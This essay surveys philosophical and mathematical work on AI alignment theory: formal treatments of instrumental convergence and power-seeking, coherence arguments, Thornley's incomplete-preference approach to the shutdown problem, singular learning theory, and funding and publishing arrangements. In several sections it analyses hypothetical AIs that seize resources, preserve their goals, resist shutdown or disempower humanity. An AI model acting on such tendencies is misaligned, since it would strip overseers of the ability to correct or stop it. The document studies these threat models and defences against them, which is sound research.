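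Open Philanthropy published reviews of the report alongside it. Carlsmith said he had asked some reviewers because he expected them to disagree, in either direction, and others to see how thoughtful people with different backgrounds would react. Still others had answered a note to the Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. When a reader was surprised that so few reviewers were mainstream machine learning researchers, Carlsmith replied that he would like more but had not prioritized them. Soares thought the total probability should be above 77%, while Thorstad put it far below 1%. Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, compared a misaligned AI to China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and probably seeks power, and said that competition usually keeps such agents in check. This is an objection to the fifth premise and doesn't require rejecting the first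 four.

A shorter version of the report came out in 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume that Thorstad co-edited. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues mainly against that version.

### The fellowship and the special issue

Until 2023, a few individuals did this rewriting. That year the Center for AI Safety ran a fellowship that paid philosophers to work on AI. One fellow, Dmitri Gallow, then at the Australian Catholic University, used decision theory to study instrumental convergence, according to the Center's *Dmitri Gallow* page. He later thanked ten other fellows for their help. Another fellow, Elliott Thornley, wrote on his LessWrong profile (EJT) that he had mostly worked on the moral importance of future generations and would mostly work on AI from then on.

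One of the fellows, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. Kirk-Giannini announced its first paper, by Adam Bales of the Global Priorities Institute, in a LessWrong post, *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, and told readers that the paper dealt with issues they had often discussed. *Philosophical Studies* is a well-regarded general journal, so the issue brought these arguments to philosophers who don't read the forums. It was also an unusually friendly way into the journal, because both editors came from the organization that had funded several of the authors.

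### The steps of a rewrite

The papers from this period have a similar method, which another author could follow:

1. Number the premises, and separate any that a single sentence runs together. Bostrom wrote that certain things would help agents with many different goals, "implying" that many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, treats these as two claims, because being a billionaire would help him but he isn't at all likely to try to become one.
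2. Define the terms that carry the argument. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely, one has to ask "more likely than what?", and Sharadin argues that the existing philosophical accounts don't support the alarming conclusion.
3. Find the nearest existing debate. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, start from an argument in metaethics. If you learned that someone had slipped you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia, you would no longer be justified in believing it, though it might be true. Some philosophers think natural selection gave us our moral values in much the same way. Philosophers had debated this for two decades, but Dale and Saad report that nobody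 had discussed it in work on alignment, where it bears directly on whether AI should simply follow human preferences.
4. Weaken the conclusion to what the premises support. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, says at the outset that he will defend only one premise of the argument for catastrophe, and only in part.

The last step is the one that informal authors are most likely to resent, but it often makes the claim easier to defend.

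### Instrumental convergence with random desires

The informal argument is that an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if nobody switches it off and it has more computers. The same is true of an AI with almost any other goal, such as making paperclips. So even if we know nothing about an AI's final goal, we should expect it to protect itself, protect its goal, improve its own thinking, develop technology and acquire resources. People might interfere with all of this, so the AI has a reason to disempower them. Several researchers, including Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares at MIRI, had built formal models of this argument, but their models relied on specific assumptions about the AI's surroundings.

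Gallow accepted that we don't know what an agent will want and asked what follows. His model gives each possible world a number for how much the agent wants it, and treats these numbers as random to represent our ignorance. The numbers are independent of each other, and each has the same mean and a distribution symmetric around it. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own desires.

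If the agent has random desires and can either carry on calculating or pause to seize more computers, each option is equally likely to be the better one. Gallow proved that this holds for any two options in a one-off decision. More computers would help the agent calculate, but the desires in his model cover everything about a world, including how the agent got there, so the agent might dislike the pause more than it likes the extra digits. It is reasonable to guess that an AI trained to calculate digits will care about digits, but that guess relies on knowledge of how people train AI, which the original argument was not supposed to need.

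With more than two options, or several decisions in a row, random desires do favour some choices:

- An agent tends to choose options that leave less to chance. If one option leads to a certain outcome, another to a coin toss between two outcomes and a third to an even lottery over four, then the chances that each is best are about 38%, 33% and 29%, if the desires follow a normal distribution. The more outcomes a lottery covers, the more it averages out the agent's likes and dislikes, so it is less often the best option and also less often the worst.
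- An agent tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. It compares one world with the better of two others. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three.
- An agent tends to keep its options open. Suppose it sees a different prize on each of five days and can take only one. The first prize is the best of the five only one time in five, so the agent waits 80% of the time.

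Gallow shows that even a strong tendency to keep options open, such as 80%, need not be a tendency to seek power in any ordinary sense, or even to stay alive. Suppose an agent can play Russian roulette or take a safe option that ends the game, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. If the game lasts at most five rounds, there are six plans: take the safe option in round one, two, three, four or five, or never take it. Five of the six begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent that is equally likely to adopt each plan, and then sticks to it, has a five in six chance of playing in the first round.

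Gallow found clear support for only one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation, which holds in many decisions but not all. He found no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. The three tendencies he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. An option can also be more likely than any alternative and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion favour round numbers, but few will pick exactly 500,000,000.

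### Replies to Gallow

Tarsney set out to recover the part of the thesis that seemed right to him. In his framework, an agent cares about final outcomes, and its power is the range of probabilities it can give them. Suppose an agent values three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. If it is powerless, each has a probability of one third, for an expected value of 0.5. A slightly more powerful agent can move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other, so it moves them from the worst to the best, for an expected value of 0.6. An agent with different preferences would move them elsewhere, but every agent gains something unless it is indifferent between all the outcomes. The agent in this example would accept up to a one in six chance of the worst outcome in exchange for this power.

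Tarsney proved that an agent with random preferences will almost certainly choose more power when it widens the agent's options in every direction. If more power only adds some options and removes none, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make such results trivial, and Tarsney admits that his results are elementary. He defends them partly because they cover more familiar goals, such as survival and free information. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so surviving adds options and removes none. Free information works the same way, because the agent can always ignore it.

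Most real choices close some options and open others, and here Tarsney found a limit. Suppose there are four outcomes. With one kind of power, the agent can rule out any one of them and get each of the other three with equal probability. With another kind, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. The expected values depend on what the agent is like:

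| | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An easily pleased agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Ranking one position as more powerful therefore doesn't predict which one an unknown agent will choose. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict such choices.

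The prediction is more reliable for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find such power tempting, unless they already expect to do very well or trying to get it would require great sacrifices. We may learn little from the thesis about a world of many competing agents.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that agents tend to prefer having more options. They differ mainly over whether the agent cares only about where it ends up. If it also cares about how it gets there, then seizing computers and leaving them alone never lead to quite the same outcomes, so gaining power no longer just adds to the outcomes the agent could already reach. Tarsney raises this problem himself and suggests that, if we know nothing about the agent, it is no more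 likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so a weaker tendency towards power could remain.

Thorstad objected to a later step. Even if many agents would pursue power, the argument for catastrophe works only if they pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He noted that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. He argued that an AI would disempower humanity only if it cared far too little about the harm of doing so, or valued something else so highly that it outweighed that harm. A slightly misaligned AI, such as one that valued people drinking green tea a little too much, would not meet either condition.

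This is a real gap in the informal argument, though Thorstad's evidence that capable AI won't be so badly misaligned is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused. A model's answer shows that it can identify the right response, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do over a long task. Tarsney also points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to justify the worry.

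Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss Gallow's result in the journal *Philosophy of AI* and compare power-seeking AI to nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue against goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow had kept. They say that an agent that gives up its goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This seems to overlook the moment of decision. An agent that wants paperclips and judges the future by its present desires can foresee that changing them will lead to fewer paperclips, which gives it a reason not to change them. Forum readers also raised objections, and one of the authors answered some of them in the comments on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the LessWrong post about the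 paper.

### Coherence arguments

Tarsney assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility, meaning that it weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Many alignment researchers thought they had an argument that any sufficiently capable agent must do this. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the basic idea. If you would rather be in San Francisco than San Jose, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in San Jose than Berkeley, you will spend a lot of money on taxis and end up where you started. Yudkowsky presented this as one of a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point to expected utility.

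Philosophers and economists usually describe an expected utility maximizer by four conditions on its preferences, which come from the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed in the same way with a chance of some C.
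- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it would give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, but not when that chance is large enough.

Bales set out the argument with three premises and rejected all of them. The first is that an agent that breaks any of these conditions is exploitable, meaning that someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off. The second is that advanced AI will not be exploitable. The third is that knowing that AI will act as an expected utility maximizer helps us predict what it will do.

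He argued against the first by pointing to continuity. Suppose an agent violates continuity by refusing to accept any risk of a disaster, however small, for a small gain. It might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of the disaster, and also to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the penny slightly reduces the risk.

He argued against the second premise by pointing out that company boards operate under strong competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of cycle as the taxi rides. An exploitable agent loses nothing unless someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Such a person can usually find an easier way to cheat it, such as lying. Making an agent's preferences perfectly consistent also takes computation and design effort that could make it better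 at something else. Bales concluded that competitive pressure will probably push AI towards expected utility maximization, but not all the way. He cites Grace (2021), *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which had defended a related idea on the website AI Impacts.

The last premise fails for a different reason. If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, every course of behaviour maximizes some utility function, so the theory predicts nothing until we know something about the agent's goals. Suppose an agent swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. We could say that it likes bananas best at one o'clock, carrots at two and apples at three, and that it has maximized its utility perfectly. One reader of the LessWrong announcement of *Will AI avoid exploitation?* thought the theory could still be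 useful to an observer who is worse at the task than the AI. For example, a poor chess player may have no better way to predict a good player's moves than to expect good ones.

### Thornley's objection

Thornley went after the theorems themselves, in a forum post that EJT wrote as part of the fellowship. *There are no coherence theorems* looks up the results that alignment researchers had cited, and finds that none of them says what the argument needs:

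| Result | What it establishes | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that meet certain conditions fit expected utility | A link to exploitation |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept bets that lose for certain | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Preferences and exploitation |
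| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy beats maximizes expected utility | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

There are separate arguments that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited, and Thornley thought they failed too. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it to the album. It probably wouldn't, so you have a "preferential gap" between them. Suppose you own the egg and a dollar. You might swap them for the album, since you don't prefer either, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which would leave you a dollar poorer.

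You can avoid this without changing your preferences by refusing any option worse than one you have already turned down. If you gave up the egg and the dollar, you would not then accept the egg alone. Thornley argues that an agent that knows in advance what it will be offered can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences. The agent must remember what it has turned down, so a designer would need to build in that memory. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that agents with gaps in their preferences would still make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers with several theorems to the contrary.

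Bales says that any behaviour can fit expected utility theory, while Thornley says that the behaviour of an agent with preferential gaps cannot. They disagree because Bales lets us redescribe the outcomes after watching the agent, whereas Thornley fixes the options first and asks how the agent would choose between them if one became slightly better.

The liveliest dispute in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* was about novelty. One commenter called Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem odd, since any short description of a theorem in English leaves out some conditions. The commenter had already argued that no coherence argument shows an agent must have preferences at all, and considered the point about completeness a restatement of this. Thornley agreed about the substance but replied that nobody had said the standard claim was false. Both have a case, since the earlier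 objection was more general, but Thornley tied it to a named condition, so readers could connect it to an existing literature. The money-pump argument he answers comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang's 1997 work, and Bales had co-written a paper on decisions with incomplete preferences in 2014.

### From an objection to a design

Thornley then used preferential gaps to work on an old alignment problem. In 2015 Soares and colleagues had asked how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) breaks this down into three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult. Roughly, an agent that cares whether someone presses the button will try to influence whether they do, agents that discriminate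 finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often care, and the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents than the earlier results, which applied only to agents that maximize expected utility. Each theorem's conditions are also explicit, so a designer can look for one that an agent could safely violate. He calls this work "constructive decision theory" because it is about how we want artificial agents to choose, whereas older branches are about how people do or should choose.

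*The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* proposes designing agents that violate completeness. Designers would train the agent to have no preference between any two futures in which it runs for different lengths of time, while it still has preferences between futures of the same length. Because this is a preferential gap, adding a small bonus to one future wouldn't make the agent prefer it, so the agent would have no reason to give anything up to run for longer or shorter. The suggested training method gives the agent less reward if it keeps choosing futures of the same length. Thornley turned a flaw in an argument about AI risk into a way to reduce that risk, and probably wouldn't have done so by only telling forum readers to cite their theorems more carefully.

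### Gains and complaints

The rewrites attracted precise objections, which led to further papers. Tarsney replied with a theorem to Gallow's article and Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Rewriting also brought people into the field. Thornley changed his subject after the fellowship, and the paper by Southan and colleagues came out of a reading group that Bales led. But the group is still small. Tarsney thanks Thorstad, Thornley, Sharadin and Bales for comments, and several of the authors were fellows together, so they may share blind spots much as forum readers do.

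Most of the delay in getting these arguments into journals came before anyone tried to write for one. Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent is exploitable unless it maximizes expected utility, and Bales's reply came out 16 years later. Gallow's article on the instrumental convergence thesis came 12 years after the thesis was stated, and Thornley's paper on the shutdown problem came nine years after that problem was posed. Once the work began, it went fairly quickly. Gallow posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, during the 2023 fellowship and published the article in 2024. The journal accepted Thornley's paper in April 2024 and put it online ten weeks later.

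A rewrite can also lose parts of the original argument. Bostrom never said that an AI's desires would be random in Gallow's exact sense, and Gallow sets aside the questions of whether an AI must have desires and how training would shape them. An advocate of the original argument may feel that the proofs address a simplified version of it. Yudkowsky has said that to understand utility as he does, people would need to do exercises that he doesn't know how to prescribe. If so, neither a list of premises nor an essay will capture his reasons, and he can hardly expect strangers to be persuaded by reasons he can't state.

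These papers credit their sources. Bales traces his argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky and lists several forum discussions, and Thornley credits the shutdown problem to Soares and colleagues in his first paragraphs. Forum authors might also fear that academics will cite the journal version and forget the source. Later readers are more likely to do this, since they may know only the article and have no reason to look further back.

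The authors have said little about how referees reacted. Gallow's acknowledgements mention the other fellows and four audiences, but no referees. The abstracts of his draft and the published paper open with the same words, so review doesn't seem to have changed his main claim, though the title lost its question mark and "Convergence" became "Divergence". Thornley's paper was once called "The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems". The published subtitle, "an AI engineering puzzle for decision theorists", gives philosophers a reason to read it, but it is unclear whether a referee asked for the change.

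## Working with academics

Academics who join while a theory is still taking shape can point out earlier work much sooner than a referee could. Theorists and academics have tried several arrangements, which differ a good deal in what they ask of each side:

| Arrangement | What the alignment side provides | What academics provide | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited workshop | Travel costs and a list of problems | A few days or weeks | FairBot |
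| University group | Problems, and often the doctoral students | Years of supervision | The off-switch game |
| Fellowship | A stipend and a mentor | About three months | Some of the research behind Simplex |
| Imported theory | Time to learn it properly | Years, sometimes a career | A way to estimate a network's complexity |
| Funded problems | Money, written questions and an adviser | A proposal, then the research | 60 projects under way |

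### Workshops

MIRI began holding research workshops in 2012. It invited mathematicians and computer scientists to work on open problems in small groups, usually for about a week. The FairBot paper came out of a 2013 workshop, when Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley. The mathematical physicist John Baez attended another that December and explained some of MIRI's work on logic and probability on his blog. Soares went to the same workshop and joined MIRI's staff a few months later. A week is long enough to start a paper, but someone has to finish it, and most professors go home to their own research. The workshops were probably better at recruiting young researchers than at winning over established specialists.

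Philosophers set the agenda at Cambridge. In May 2015 they held a conference on self-prediction in decision theory and AI, where MIRI's researchers spoke. From 2017 philosophers in Cambridge and Munich ran a series of workshops on decision theory and the future of AI, and the journal *Synthese* later published a special issue on the subject. These meetings were easier for the philosophers, who could give papers in their usual way, than for MIRI's researchers, who had to defend their ideas before people who had worked on Newcomb's problem for decades.

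### University groups

A university group can work on the same question for years, and its students have to learn the literature because they need publishable results. Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon started in 2022. Oesterheld, who had written on decision theory outside academia, became one of Conitzer's doctoral students.

One of the lab's papers, by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues (2023), is about agents that forget what they have done. In a standard example, a driver comes to two identical junctions and at each one can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4 and driving past both is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the expected value is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest when p is two thirds. Tewolde and colleagues showed that finding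 the best plan in such games amounts to maximizing a polynomial, which is NP-hard in general. Finding a plan that a causal decision theorist would have no reason to change partway through seems to be easier. Forum authors had argued for years about which decision theory suits a forgetful or copied agent, and the lab turned part of that argument into a question that complexity theorists could answer.

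Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Its researchers took up the shutdown problem in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). Suppose a robot thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its owner. If the robot goes ahead, the average is 2. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner knows the plan's value and switches the robot off when that value is negative, the average is 5. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. Ryan Carey, then at MIRI, replied that this reason can vanish if the designers made a mistake in the robot's model of people. MIRI had wanted an agent that would shut down even if its designers had got its goals wrong, so the Berkeley game, though a good result, addresses a neighbouring problem.

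MIRI had the least to explain to Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University, because his students and MIRI's researchers already used much of the same mathematics. Hutter had developed AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight, before MIRI had a technical agenda. One of his students, Jan Leike, wrote the grain of truth paper with two people from MIRI. Alignment researchers therefore have good reason to look first for academics who already study idealized agents, though a group that shares their assumptions is less likely to question them.

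### Fellowships and imported specialists

The PIBBSS fellowship, now under an organization called Principles of Intelligence, recruits researchers from more distant subjects, such as physics, neuroscience, biology and economics. Since 2022 it has paired them with alignment mentors for about three months at a time. Fellows can't master alignment in that time, but they can recognize ideas from their own subjects right away.

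The neuroscientist Adam Shai did some of his work on computational mechanics as a PIBBSS affiliate. Physicists began developing this theory in the 1980s to study how much an observer must remember about a process to predict it. Shai and Paul Riechers, a physicist trained in the theory, later founded Simplex, a research organization that applies it to neural networks.

In their best-known experiment, Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained a small language model on symbols from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer would revise its probabilities for the three states after each symbol. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each set can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form a fractal. The researchers found the same fractal in the model's internal activity. Riechers already knew the theory that predicted it, so they knew what to look for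 and didn't have to rediscover the theory.

### Singular learning theory, from statistics to alignment

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students developed singular learning theory over about two decades. Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, applied it first to neural networks and only later to alignment, as he explained in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024).

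The borrowed part starts from a fault in older statistics, whose standard results assume that a model has one best setting of its parameters and that its error rises in every direction from there, like the sides of a bowl. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, calls models that fit these assumptions regular and all others singular. Models with layers or hidden variables are generally singular. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the right output is always 0, the network is perfect whenever a = 0 or b = 0. These settings form two crossing lines, and the error near the crossing is not bowl-shaped.

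Watanabe uses a theorem from algebraic geometry to replace such shapes with simpler ones and calculate a number λ, the learning coefficient. It measures how complex a solution effectively is. A regular model with two parameters has a λ of 1, while the network with the crossing lines has a λ of ½. With n examples, an ideal Bayesian learner roughly favours the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ ln n, where L is the average error. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has an error of 0.49 and a λ of 50:

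| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,361 |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,576 |

With more data, the learner switches from the simple solution to the complex one. The theory predicts that this switch happens suddenly during learning, with error dropping as complexity rises. Alignment researchers want to know when a model changes this way, because it may start to behave differently in situations its trainers haven't tested.

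Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so to apply the theory to real networks, Murfet, the statistician Susan Wei and colleagues defined a local version and estimated it by sampling settings near the trained one. Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob tried the estimate on a small network that does modular (clock-style) addition. *My hopes for alignment* calls their result "the most beautiful verification of a theoretical prediction in my lifetime". Engineers don't train networks by Bayesian updating, so researchers also need experiments to test whether the theory applies to ordinary training. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) connects this work to safety, arguing that alignment requires understanding how data shapes a network's structure and the way it generalizes.

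The people who brought singular learning theory into alignment also taught it. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) announced a two-week meeting with a week of tutorials before the research talks. Timaeus, a nonprofit that initially focused on the theory, was founded later that year, and Murfet eventually gave up a tenured post to direct its research.

Watanabe approves of alignment researchers' use of the branch of learning theory he founded. He wrote in 2024 that they were now building a theoretical foundation for alignment on it. He has an interest in the theory's success, but he would probably also notice if they had misunderstood it.

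A researcher who had helped to test the estimate on modular addition was more critical in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepting Watanabe's theorems but doubting that they describe real networks. The theorems hold when the amount of data grows without limit and the network stays the same size, but real networks have so many parameters that the amount of data needed could be exponentially large.

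The singularity must also be exact. If the right output in the two-weight example is 0.001 times the input, the perfect settings form smooth curves that no longer cross. The critic's own example, for which the exact answer is known, splits a large matrix from a network into two smaller ones. Watanabe's limit requires some of the numbers that describe the matrix to be zero and the rest to be clearly larger. In practice they decrease gradually from largest to smallest, and the prediction gets even the rate of growth wrong. The critic admires Timaeus's experiments, but thinks they confirm a looser connection between learning and statistical physics that doesn't depend on singularities.

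If the critic is right, alignment researchers have gained a useful measurement tool but not the guarantees that came with it. They at least avoided reinventing the theory, and because they kept Watanabe's name for it and his definitions, a specialist could say exactly which assumption fails.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tried to interest academics by listing alignment problems in the terms of their fields and offering to pay for answers. One of these lists, *Learning Theory*, asks, for example, whether a system for supervising AI can decline to judge unsafe questions and still keep its regret within a bound. Under each topic, AISI separates established problems from "new questions where we are not aware of prior work", so an applicant who knows of prior work can say so before anyone pays to repeat it.

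The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. That was a lot for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million in the previous year. By the time UK AISI published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications, with an average grant of £450,000. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported OpenAI's statement that its money did not influence the selection.

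The winners include people who would probably never have posted on LessWrong. Two leading economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems. They are asking, among other things, what a designer gains by making a system forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing whether a training method from physics makes it easier to predict which solution a network will reach.

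AISI also offers each project a researcher who knows alignment and can discuss ideas throughout. This may matter as much as the money, because an economist can recognize an old theorem but may not know which version of a problem an alignment researcher needs solved. It is too early to judge the results.

### How to approach an academic

Few theorists have AISI's £27 million, but any of them can put questions to academics the way AISI does. A theorist's first message should contain a question that the academic can understand without reading a forum post. For example, before writing its paper on delayed feedback, MIRI could have asked, "Is there a known regret bound for online prediction when outcomes can arrive arbitrarily late?"

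The message should also mention the academic's closest result and where it seems to stop applying. For Joulani and colleagues, that would be when the number of missing outcomes grows as fast as the number of rounds. This shows that the sender has read the paper, and if the sender has misread it, the academic's correction is useful in itself.

A request to an academic needs a clear end. "Is this lemma known?" is a much easier request to accept than "Would you like to work on alignment?", and an academic who enjoys the first question may ask for another. If the work will take more than a few hours, it is better to offer to pay for a student's time, since professors usually have more ideas than they have time to pursue, and students need problems they can finish.

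Alignment researchers and academics should agree on authorship before the work starts, because fields have different customs. Mathematicians and economists usually list authors alphabetically, while in machine learning the first author normally did most of the work. Forum software can also affect the order. The founders of Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, listed themselves alphabetically in their announcement but moved one name to the front, because a post from a newer account would have had to wait for screening. Collaborators should also agree on where to publish, whether a preprint can appear first and whether the paper will mention AI risk.

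### How collaborations go wrong

The most common danger is probably that academics, who need a publishable result, will tend to change the problem until they can get one, as the Berkeley researchers arguably did with the shutdown problem. Silverstein helped develop the training method that her project is testing, so in that case the method came before the question. Neither choice is a mistake, and a solvable neighbouring problem is often the best place to start. But the theorist should write down at the start which features of the problem must stay fixed, and the paper should state any that changed.

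Timescales also differ. A doctorate takes four or five years, while Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few. They argue that groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so very few times before then, so they want their researchers in one building. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, though $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs. By August 2026 Resolution had merged with Timaeus and had nearly 30 staff, according to *Open Thread 445*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The founders admit that one drawback is that they don't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, which universities are good at providing.

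Funders can be less patient than academics. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Some of the team that ran the project had left to found Resolution, and their departure may have been a factor. A professor who had planned three years of a student's work around the second round would have reason to be wary of the field.

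Some academics lend a project their name but little time. This is hard to document because nobody publishes records of how much time advisers give. A well-known adviser may still help with fundraising, but won't catch a repeated theorem in a draft they haven't read. Levinstein set a better example by putting his name on a paper and defending it in his own field's terms. Theorists can ask an adviser for something specific, such as comments on the related-work section by a certain date, and look for someone less famous if they don't get it.

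### How much academia already contributes

Some people in the field think academics already do much of the relevant work without calling it alignment. The argument depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose that 90,000 academics work on AI, that 2% of their work bears on alignment, and that this 2% is a fifth as useful as work aimed directly at alignment. Their contribution would equal that of 360 full-time alignment researchers. If the 2% is only a fiftieth as useful, the figure falls to 36.

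Sceptics prefer the lower figure or something close to zero. They think people working on another problem will rarely solve the hard parts of alignment. In formal verification, for example, academics can prove that a program meets a specification, but nobody can yet write the specification for "does not manipulate people", and the proof is of little use without it.

The history of alignment theory supports the sceptics' view that academia doesn't have the answers to alignment problems, but also their opponents' view that it has useful tools. Tennenholtz was working on internet commerce, Kalai and Lehrer on repeated games, and Watanabe on statistics. None of them solved an alignment problem, but people who cared about alignment later adapted their results. An author deciding whether to consult a specialist also needn't care how useful academic work is on average, because one relevant theorem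 can save months of work.

Agent foundations researchers may now find such advice easier to get. Garrabrant, Demski and Sam Eisenstat, all formerly at MIRI, have joined Resolution's new agent foundations team with two others. Gillen acknowledges in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that their questions overlap with ones that philosophers, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have long studied. One of the team's first projects is looking for better foundations for game theory, a subject in which forum authors have repeated published work. Their new colleagues include a former professor of mathematics, but the announcement doesn't name a game theorist.

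## Setting up a journal for alignment research

MIRI's researchers, and the philosophers who rewrote arguments about AI risk, had to fit their work to other fields' journals and conferences. Since 2024 the organizers of ILIAD, the conference on the mathematics of alignment, have been trying to build a refereed venue for alignment, partly out of concern about reinvention. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, wrote that some academics think alignment researchers are "often re-inventing the wheel" and neglecting earlier literature, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow, incremental and unwilling to face the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel found substantial truth in many of the complaints on both sides.

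### Two trial issues

The organizers started with conference proceedings. About 120 people attended the first ILIAD in 2024, and nine workshop papers from it came out more than eight months later. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, each submitter had to review two randomly assigned papers, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. This is a poor way to catch repeated results, because such a reviewer has probably read the same forums as the author but doesn't know the paper's subject.

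For the second issue, the proceedings of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, the organizers offered referees $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One referee of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public assessment to help people decide whether to read the paper. This came to about $850 a paper, including the abstract and an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each. By April 2026 the organizers had not yet paid anyone or asked the referees what they thought of the scheme. The first reports had arrived promptly, but referees were slow to reply to authors after the conference. The organizers wondered whether payment should depend on the whole discussion, though they couldn't separate the effect of payment from that of the conference deadline.

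The instructions for reviewer abstracts suggested 150 to 500 words on the paper's contents, strengths, caveats and relationship to earlier work. Referees were also asked to describe each deficiency concretely instead of calling something weak. The organizers had expected authors and referees to quarrel over the wording, but there was very little conflict.

### How referees described earlier work

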